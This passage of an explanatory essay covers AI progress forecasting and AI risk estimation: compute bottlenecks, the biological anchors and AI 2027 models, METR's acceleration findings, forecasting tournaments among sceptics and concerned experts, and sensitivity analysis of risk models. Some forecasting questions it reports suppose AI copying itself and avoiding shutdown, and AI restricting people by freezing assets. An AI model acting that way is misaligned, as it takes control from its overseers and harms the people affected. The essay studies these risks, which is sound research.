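The calculation of r above assumes that research requires only thinking. AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and AI makes its researchers ten times as productive. If they can replace some experiments with better reasoning or smaller tests, progress speeds up a lot. If every new idea needs a full-sized experiment, they still get only 100 results a month.

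The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, computing power and labour replace each other easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, gives an elasticity near zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve little without extra chips.

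The two results are opposite because they rest on different structural assumptions about what counts as an experiment. More precise data on chips and wages wouldn't help much until researchers agree on that. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials, which could help if they show what researchers do when chips are scarce.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects progress to depend heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI with better taste would learn more from each experiment, and companies with plenty of automated labour could move into research that needs fewer chips. But there may be limits to how much small experiments can teach researchers about how a very large system behaves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists other possible bottlenecks, including human labour, training data and the computing power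 for the final training run.

Human work can limit the pace of research even when AI is very good at one part of the job. Readers discussing a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, considered a case in which coding takes up half of researchers' time and the other half can't be automated. If each kind of work needs the other, even instant coding can at most double the researchers' output. A large increase in the code a company writes is therefore weak evidence of an equal increase in its research output.

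Tadepalli's 49% leaves out experiments, because the model includes only the chips that run automated researchers. Someone who treated 49% as a probability anyway, and thought there was a 50% chance that experiments would stop the loop, would lower it to about 25%.

### How much is this like a firestorm?

An r of 1 is a threshold, like the point at which a city fire becomes strong enough to carry its smoke into the stratosphere. In both cases the best estimates lie close to the threshold, and the outcomes on either side are very different. As with soot, a forecaster who thinks r is equally likely to be 0.6 or 2 shouldn't run the model with the average, 1.3.

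The threshold for r is much less sharp, though. In the earlier example, the tenth doubling after the one that took 12 months takes about 7 months if r is 1.07 and 19 months if r is 0.93. By then software efficiency has risen more than 600-fold in both cases. Unlike a fire just too weak to loft its smoke, an AI feedback loop with r just below 1 could still have a large effect before it faded. Growth in the supply of chips would make the threshold even less sharp.

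Whether r is above 1 is a less useful question than it seems, because two people who put r at 0.95 and 1.05 could still expect similar progress over the next few years. A disagreement between 0.5 and 2 matters far more. The speed-up when AI takes over the research also matters, because a fast start with an r of 0.9 could leave people less time to react than a slow start with an r of 1.1.

### Biological anchors

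The best-known earlier forecast of when advanced AI would arrive went wrong because of one parameter. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when companies could afford that much, and her median date was around 2050.

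Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that removing all the biological comparisons, or "anchors", except the most plausible one barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel. Critics had concentrated on these anchors, some of which were strange, such as an estimate of all the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history.

The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for training. Cotra assumed about 30% per year, mostly from one study of image recognition, while Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. With some smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold per year instead of 3.6-fold.

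Astral Codex Ten puts the gap AI had to cross at about twelve powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold per year would close that gap in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold per year would close it in about 12. Making the target ten times larger adds less than two years at the slower rate. The growth rate therefore mattered much more than the exact target.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She later moved her median forecast to 2040. Davidson published an updated version of the model in 2023 with a median of 2043, and rerunning that version with Epoch's growth rates gives 2030.

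Cotra's model let readers change its inputs, but it gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, thought it was overconfident because it used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. A formal sensitivity analysis with wide ranges might have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more of Cotra's time.

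### The AI 2027 model and its curve

More recent forecasts have mostly extrapolated AI's performance on tests. METR measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. According to Tadepalli, the longest time horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023 onwards.

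In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group presented it as a fast scenario. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests treating it as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

The timelines model behind the story extended METR's trend until AI could far outperform a company's best programmers. It also allowed for AI speeding up its own development before that point. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, put a 45% chance on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last.

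The pseudonymous critic titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected above all to this curve. An example shows why its shape matters so much. Suppose the next doubling takes 5 months, and compare a steady trend with one in which each doubling is 10% shorter than the last:

| Increase in task length | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 50 months | 33 months |
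| 1 million times (20 doublings) | 100 months | 44 months |
| 1 trillion times (40 doublings) | 200 months | 49 months |

The shrinking doubling times add up to 50 months, even if there are infinitely many doublings. Anyone who chooses this curve therefore assumes that AI will reach any target within about four years, and evidence about the starting point or the target can change the date only slightly. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had found the curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero before reading the critique.

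AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts a few mistakes and disagrees with most of the criticisms. The group defended the idea behind the curve because it expects AI eventually to outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon must go to infinity at some point. This is a good argument that the trend will eventually bend upwards, but it doesn't show when the bend starts or how sharp it is.

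### A larger error elsewhere

The group replaced the model in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a comparison that shows how much the curve had mattered. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential, a difference of 20 months. The new model, which also assumes superexponential growth in its median case, predicted December 2031. The authors attribute the five-year delay to four changes:

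| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it reaches full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |

About half of the debate had concerned the shape of one curve, but the old model also contained a mistake that most readers had missed. It assumed that software research never gets harder, so doubling researchers' productivity would permanently double the pace of progress. The authors wrote that they "didn't realize this implicit assumption". They also found a bug in how the model estimated AI's contribution between the present and full coding automation. A sensitivity analysis that varied only the listed inputs would not reveal either problem.

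The new model also changes the feedback loop, which now depends on whether AI's research taste improves fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the median case it doesn't, and if only taste is improving, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% of simulations they shorten at least as fast as the 30% per doubling in the old model.

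The shape of the time-horizon curve still has a large effect on the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers and a co-author of the new model, found that replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the forecast date for full coding automation by five years, to 2034. He was also unsure whether that milestone required a time horizon of one month or 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, or almost four years at 131 days per doubling.

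In August 2026 the group added a method that depends less on the curve. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates had uplift starting at 2 and the part above 1 doubling every 5 months until uplift reached 20. That part would grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

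Estimates of the starting value differ. An Anthropic staff survey gave an uplift of 4, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study and warned that these figures were probably too low. A starting value of 4 moves the date to about September 2027, and 1.1 moves it to about October 2029. Staff surveys are a weak basis for choosing between these values. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and cited research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

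### What METR found

METR's time horizons have kept rising, but they have become harder to measure. In January 2026, when the leading model had a time horizon of about 5 hours, Cotra predicted one of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a newer model had reached about 12 hours by early March, and that she then thought her forecast was much too low. The 95% interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it.

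That interval spans more than three and a half doublings. The series is good evidence that progress has been fast, but a single new measurement can't show whether the curve is bending upwards, which is what the AI 2027 dispute was about.

In the autumn of 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

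Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate of Anthropic's rate of improvement as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from an index that combines many test scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

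Counting unreleased models can change whether AI progress appears to be accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump followed by progress at the old rate. Outside forecasters who rely on public releases may therefore notice an acceleration late.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project converted this into an AI-driven pace of 1.7 times the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, that pace had less than a 4% chance of being reached by November under even the most aggressive version of its model, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters now all expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

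One of their methods kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median date of February 2027. This works if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were off. But a result to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence against its structure, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, don't have this problem, but they depend on recent trends continuing.

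### What the measurements constrain

METR's result is most informative about how fast progress is now and how much AI contributes to it. Given the result, it is hard to argue that AI contributes almost nothing. The result is also evidence against models in which AI speeds up research only after it has automated nearly everything.

It is much weaker evidence about r. Doubling research effort once would double the pace of progress at first, whatever the value of r. The pace would then gradually fall as cumulative effort caught up, unless better software kept increasing research effort. To estimate r, researchers would need to track both efficiency and research effort for longer, and METR's index measures models' capabilities rather than their efficiency.

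It also remains unclear whether limited compute will slow AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an immediate shortage of chips for experiments. But Whitfill and Wu ask about a far larger increase in automated labour, and a company could double its pace without reaching the point where chips become the limit.

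Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Choosing a research direction isn't such a task, so the result doesn't show how fast AI's research taste is improving. The AI Futures Project expects that improvement to drive any later intelligence explosion.

Outsiders can't check the most important parts of the assessment. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where modellers disagree.

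AI companies already have some of the data that would help. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli had to infer the automated share from METR's task lengths.

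## Can people who disagree about AI risk find the questions that divide them?

Models can show which assumptions matter most to an estimate of AI risk, but not what would change the mind of someone who rejects the estimate. To find that out, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly brought together people who disagree. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the nuclear forecasts compared earlier, rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for this subject, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

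The tournament's 169 participants worked through four stages between June and October. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams and, in the last stage, showed each team another team's reasoning.

After all this, the AI experts and superforecasters had not persuaded each other much. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

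Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast, as with the nuclear forecasts, gives a 25% chance of extinction after an AI catastrophe for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These estimates differ by a factor of only 1.4, while the two groups' forecasts of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity. In the nuclear forecasts, most of the gap between superforecasters and specialists came from whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

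### The near-term forecasts, three years on

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
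|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for olympiad gold had been 2035, and the experts' 2030.

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they mostly reflect a single fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, so a ratio nearer 3 to 1 is fairer. The results are also evidence only about how fast AI improves, which is one part of an extinction forecast.

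On other subjects the experts had no such advantage. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The institute also found no clear relationship between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of any long-term risk. So the olympiad result doesn't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% is too low. But it does weaken one argument for trusting that figure, that people with good forecasting records produced it. Those records come mostly from questions about politics that resolve within two years, and the same people misjudged AI over three years.

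### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates".

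The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. It chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups doesn't show how common either view is. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

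They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. This is narrower than Carlsmith's outcome, because a large population that had permanently lost power to AI wouldn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
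| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The discussions contributed little to even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

People do sometimes change their minds in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about their own experience of such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars in these projects often collect new data together, while the AI forecasters had little except each other's arguments.

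Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, since each side could summarise most of the other's case. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics, when listing the other side's best points, left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The concerned participants did list the sceptics' matching claim, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Carlsmith's chain and Soares's also differ over which outcome requires many things to happen. The sceptics may therefore have understood their opponents' individual arguments better than the way their opponents combined them.

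Another commenter thought the failure to persuade the superforecasters was strong evidence against the concerned side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is a reasonable starting point, but if survival requires many separate successes, the sceptics' case also depends on a long argument.

### What is an answer worth?

The institute scored each possible crux in two ways. The first, value of information, measures how much one person's estimate is likely to change when they learn the answer. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She will raise her estimate to 28% if it does and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't.

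35% × 28% + 65% × 15.7% = 20%

If Alice is consistent, her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must average out to her present one. The question's value therefore depends on the size of the changes. Her estimate will rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, an average change of about 5.6 points. The institute uses a logarithmic version of this measure and compares it with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On that scale, the answer to Alice's question would remove about 2% of her uncertainty.

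By the same arithmetic, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%.

Value of discrimination measures how much closer the answer to a question is likely to bring two people's estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana puts the risk at 30% and Ben at 10%. Both think there is a 50% chance that investment in AI will double, and both would raise their estimates by 5 points if it does and lower them by 5 if it doesn't. They disagree about whether tests will catch an AI copying itself, which Ana thinks is 50% likely and Ben 10%. But they agree that the risk is 55% if tests catch this and 5% if they don't.

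| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Investment doubles | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Investment doesn't double | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| Tests catch an AI copying itself | 55% | 55% | None |
| Tests find nothing | 5% | 5% | None |

News about investment would inform both Ana and Ben without changing how much they disagree. The test results would end their disagreement, because it was really about the tests.

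If two people give an event the same probability, they can't expect its outcome to bring their estimates of AI risk closer on average. If one outcome would narrow the gap, the other would widen it by enough to cancel this out. People looking for a crux should therefore focus on events whose probability they dispute.

### The questions they found

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. The table shows the median answers to some of these questions. For comparison, the groups began the project with estimates of 25% and 0.1%.

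| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
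| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The best crux was the question in the top row, which named the evaluator METR (then called ARC Evals). For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, no other question due to resolve by 2030 would reduce the disagreement more than this one.

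Even so, the reduction in disagreement was small. For this question, the institute's typical pair were a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom it calls Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk from AI at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake saw a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael saw a 31.5% chance. Yael's risk estimate would rise to 30.5% if they did and fall to 19.4% if they didn't, while Blake's would stay at about 0.2% either way. Combining their two probabilities of a positive finding gives a 22% chance of one and an expected gap between their risk estimates of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the institute's logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35%, or 1.2 points.

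Whether to expect even that much depends on whose probability is right. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, while with Blake's 15% it falls to 20.9. A positive finding would widen it to about 30 points. The gap would narrow only if the evaluators found nothing, and then only because Yael had become less worried. That narrowing would have to wait until the deadline at the end of 2030, because nobody can record a negative finding before then, though a positive one could come at any time.

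Some participants found a different question more informative. Each person's most informative question would remove 9.5% of the uncertainty for the median sceptic and 5.3% for the median concerned participant, but these were usually different questions. The sceptics looked for evidence of actual harm, or of technology capable of killing everyone, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment.

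For both groups, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Participants probably expected that people they trusted would have a good reason for changing their minds, and didn't mean that they would simply follow their peers. Still, this result suggests that neither side could say very precisely what that reason might be. The sceptics wouldn't move at all if the alignment researchers became less worried, so the answer to this question would probably widen the gap.

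Several popular topics were nearly worthless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would learn nothing from faster American growth by 2030 or from a law requiring tests before companies release AI. Participants also disagreed about what an economic boom would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried and eight would become less worried. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

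### A disagreement about dates

The two sides were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the world's population, and very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
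| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are separate medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long delay because some tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

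This makes the sceptics' forecasts easier to test than their 0.12% suggests. They expect AI's dangers to arrive slowly, and evidence about speed is already coming in. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace counts against a slow transition, though it doesn't show how long robots or deployment will take. The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people before 2100. The groups were still far apart, at 32% and 1%, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

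### Questions from interviews

A separate project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. The interviewers asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely, sometimes assuming an earlier event had happened, and that would greatly change that person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a different estimate at the end of each branch.

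The interviews produced 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For later dates they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

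The best question from the interviews was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer would remove about 6.3% of a forecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. Another interview question was whether, by 2030, AI systems would restrict people's lives on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. About 20% of the interview questions were about actual harm from AI, compared with 7% on the platforms.

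The ninefold ratio comes from only eight people, so one person who expects to change their mind a lot can greatly raise a question's average. All eight were also relatively unworried about AI, so the ratio mainly shows what would inform sceptics. The platform questions were a weak comparison, because people write and answer them for many reasons other than learning about extinction. The study is therefore better evidence that interviews are a good way to find questions than it is for the ninefold figure.

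### Have any of the answers arrived?

The answer to at least one of the 2023 questions already appears to be yes. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's remaining problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, followed in November. Under the rules, researchers at Open Philanthropy make the formal decision.

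The sceptics' forecast was closer on this question, at 20% against the concerned group's 10%. But neither group expected the outcome to change its estimate of the risk much. The median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, so a solution would, if anything, reassure them slightly. If participants would revise their estimates as they said, even such a major achievement should leave the disagreement about the same.

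The forecasters may not react to events as they predicted. In 2023 the concerned group expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention to AI. Their answers also depended on how long they thought. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%, but after about an hour, the figure was 17%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from 2030 onwards whether forecasters update as they said they would.

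The institute may get some evidence sooner from a panel it launched in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. According to the panel's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered questions in August and September 2025, including one on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. The institute so has a record of what they believed a year before the Navier–Stokes solution.

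The panel's early results show that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how large and how fast those effects will be. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to correct its first account of the results. One question asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would later say about AI progress, but the institute presented their answers as direct forecasts of that progress. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, made a similar complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* about the fifth survey, which asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters. It objected that the institute's summary called superforecasters "bullish" while the full report was more nuanced.

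In June 2026 the panel repeated an earlier question for the first time, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question, which panellists had first answered about a year earlier, was about AI's effect on society by 2040. The next survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, the same death toll that the tournament used in 2022. Repeating such questions can show whether estimates have changed, but not which event changed them, unless panellists also say beforehand how each event would affect their estimates.

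## How can AI risk models be stress-tested, and where does the comparison with nuclear winter fail?

One way to find a crux is to ask forecasters what would change their minds, and another is to alter a model and see how its output changes. Climate scientists and engineers have several standard tests of the second kind. People have tried parts of these tests on models of how fast AI will advance and, less often, on models of AI catastrophe.

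### Changing the inputs

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. The modeller moves each input in turn from the bottom of its plausible range to the top, holding the others at their central values, and records how far the output moves. The earlier table shows the results of varying Carlsmith's premises this way.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a slightly better version. For each value of one input, it draws the others at random from their plausible ranges and takes the median date at which AI does 99% of AI research. The two inputs that delay that date most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how slowly better AI leads to more automation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* also ranks the inputs of an older model, but calls its own analysis "superficial".

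Changing a model's inputs one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose, for simplicity, that soot reaches the stratosphere only if a city has plenty of fuel and the air is moist, and that each condition independently has a 50% chance of being met. If someone starts with little fuel and dry air and changes each input separately, no soot will reach the stratosphere in either case, and they would wrongly conclude that neither input matters.

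Variance-based analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs at once. It produces Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that a modeller would expect to remove by learning its true value:

index = 1 − (average variance left after learning the input ÷ variance before)

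In the soot example, the output is 1 if soot reaches the stratosphere and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of a 1 is a quarter, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time, the modeller learns that there is little fuel, which leaves no uncertainty. The other half of the time, the result still depends on moisture, with equal odds either way, so the variance is 0.25. The average remaining variance is 0.125, so the index for fuel is 1 − 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or one third. Moisture also gets a third. The last third comes from the combination of the two.

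An input's total-effect index is its first-order index plus its share of such combinations. For both fuel and moisture, the total is two thirds. *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026), an engineering paper, defines both indices for independent inputs.

Tadepalli calculated first-order indices for the model of a software intelligence explosion:

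| Input | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth in research effort | 11% |
| Spread of research tasks across different lengths | 2% |
| How easily one research task substitutes for another | 2% |
| Software's share of the growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 0% |

The last five add up to 16%, but learning all five together would remove 24% of the uncertainty. The remaining 76% is the total-effect index for efficiency progress, so most of the uncertainty involves efficiency in some way, even though learning its rate alone would remove less than half.

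The index of zero for time horizons is surprising, given how much forecasters argue about METR's trend. In this model, AI's capabilities improve fast enough for an explosion in 85% of simulations, so a somewhat different trend seldom changes the outcome. But in the AI Futures Project's model, changing the shape of the same trend moved the forecast by five years, so a low index means only that an input matters little in one model.

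How much each input appears to matter also depends on the range chosen for it. A rough check can use the highest and lowest answers that the ten reviewers gave for each of Carlsmith's premises, with probability spread evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. If the premises are independent, the difficulty of alignment accounts for 53% of the variance in the logarithm of the overall probability, and disempowerment for 32%. Leaving out one reviewer, Thorstad, who gave very low answers, changes which question looks most worth researching. The shares for alignment and disempowerment each fall to about 15%, while the share for the premise that dangerous systems are possible and affordable rises from 6% to 27%.

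It is doubtful that the inputs to AI risk models are independent as well. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, most current risk models assume independence, and modellers can rarely justify it. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection. But a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs, and estimating a correlation for each pair may add more uncertainty than it removes.

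The cyberattack models described earlier use a different measure, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the whole distribution of total risk before and after fixing one factor. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds that the factors contribute about equally, so measuring any one of them would not settle the total risk. Its estimates also become more uncertain as AI becomes more capable.

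None of these analyses can find a missing step or a bug. METR's simplified model is a partial check on the AI Futures Model's structure, because its results suggest that the larger model's conclusions don't depend much on complexity. Outside review is another partial check. The critics titotal and Peter Johnson found problems in the AI 2027 model, and the AI Futures Project reports that fixing them moved one median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029.

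### Swapping parts between models

The Los Alamos team learned the most about the soot dispute by running its own climate model with the Rutgers group's soot input. To make this kind of swap, a modeller has to find a quantity that both models pass from one stage to the next, then put one team's value into the other team's model and see how much of the disagreement disappears.

Published answers are enough to try this on Carlsmith's chain. His first three premises cover the building of AI systems that are hard to align, and his last three cover what happens once people deploy them. This table combines each half of his answers with each half of the superforecasters':

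| | Carlsmith's last three | Superforecasters' last three |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's first three | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' first three | 10% | 0.2% |

Swapping the first half changes the total by a factor of two, and swapping the second changes it by a factor of about 50. Nearly all of this disagreement is about what happens after deployment.

The swap works less well here than it did with soot, though. A teragram means the same in every climate model, but the superforecasters had their own picture of a misaligned system in mind when they put the chance of trillion-dollar failures at 25%. If Carlsmith pictured something more dangerous, totals that mix his estimates with theirs match nobody's beliefs.

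Froolow changed the structure of a risk model but kept the inputs, using the same survey answers in a race between catastrophe and alignment as in a chain of probabilities like Carlsmith's. Forecasters of AI progress have mostly changed individual numbers, such as the growth rates in the biological anchors model.

### Running a model on the past

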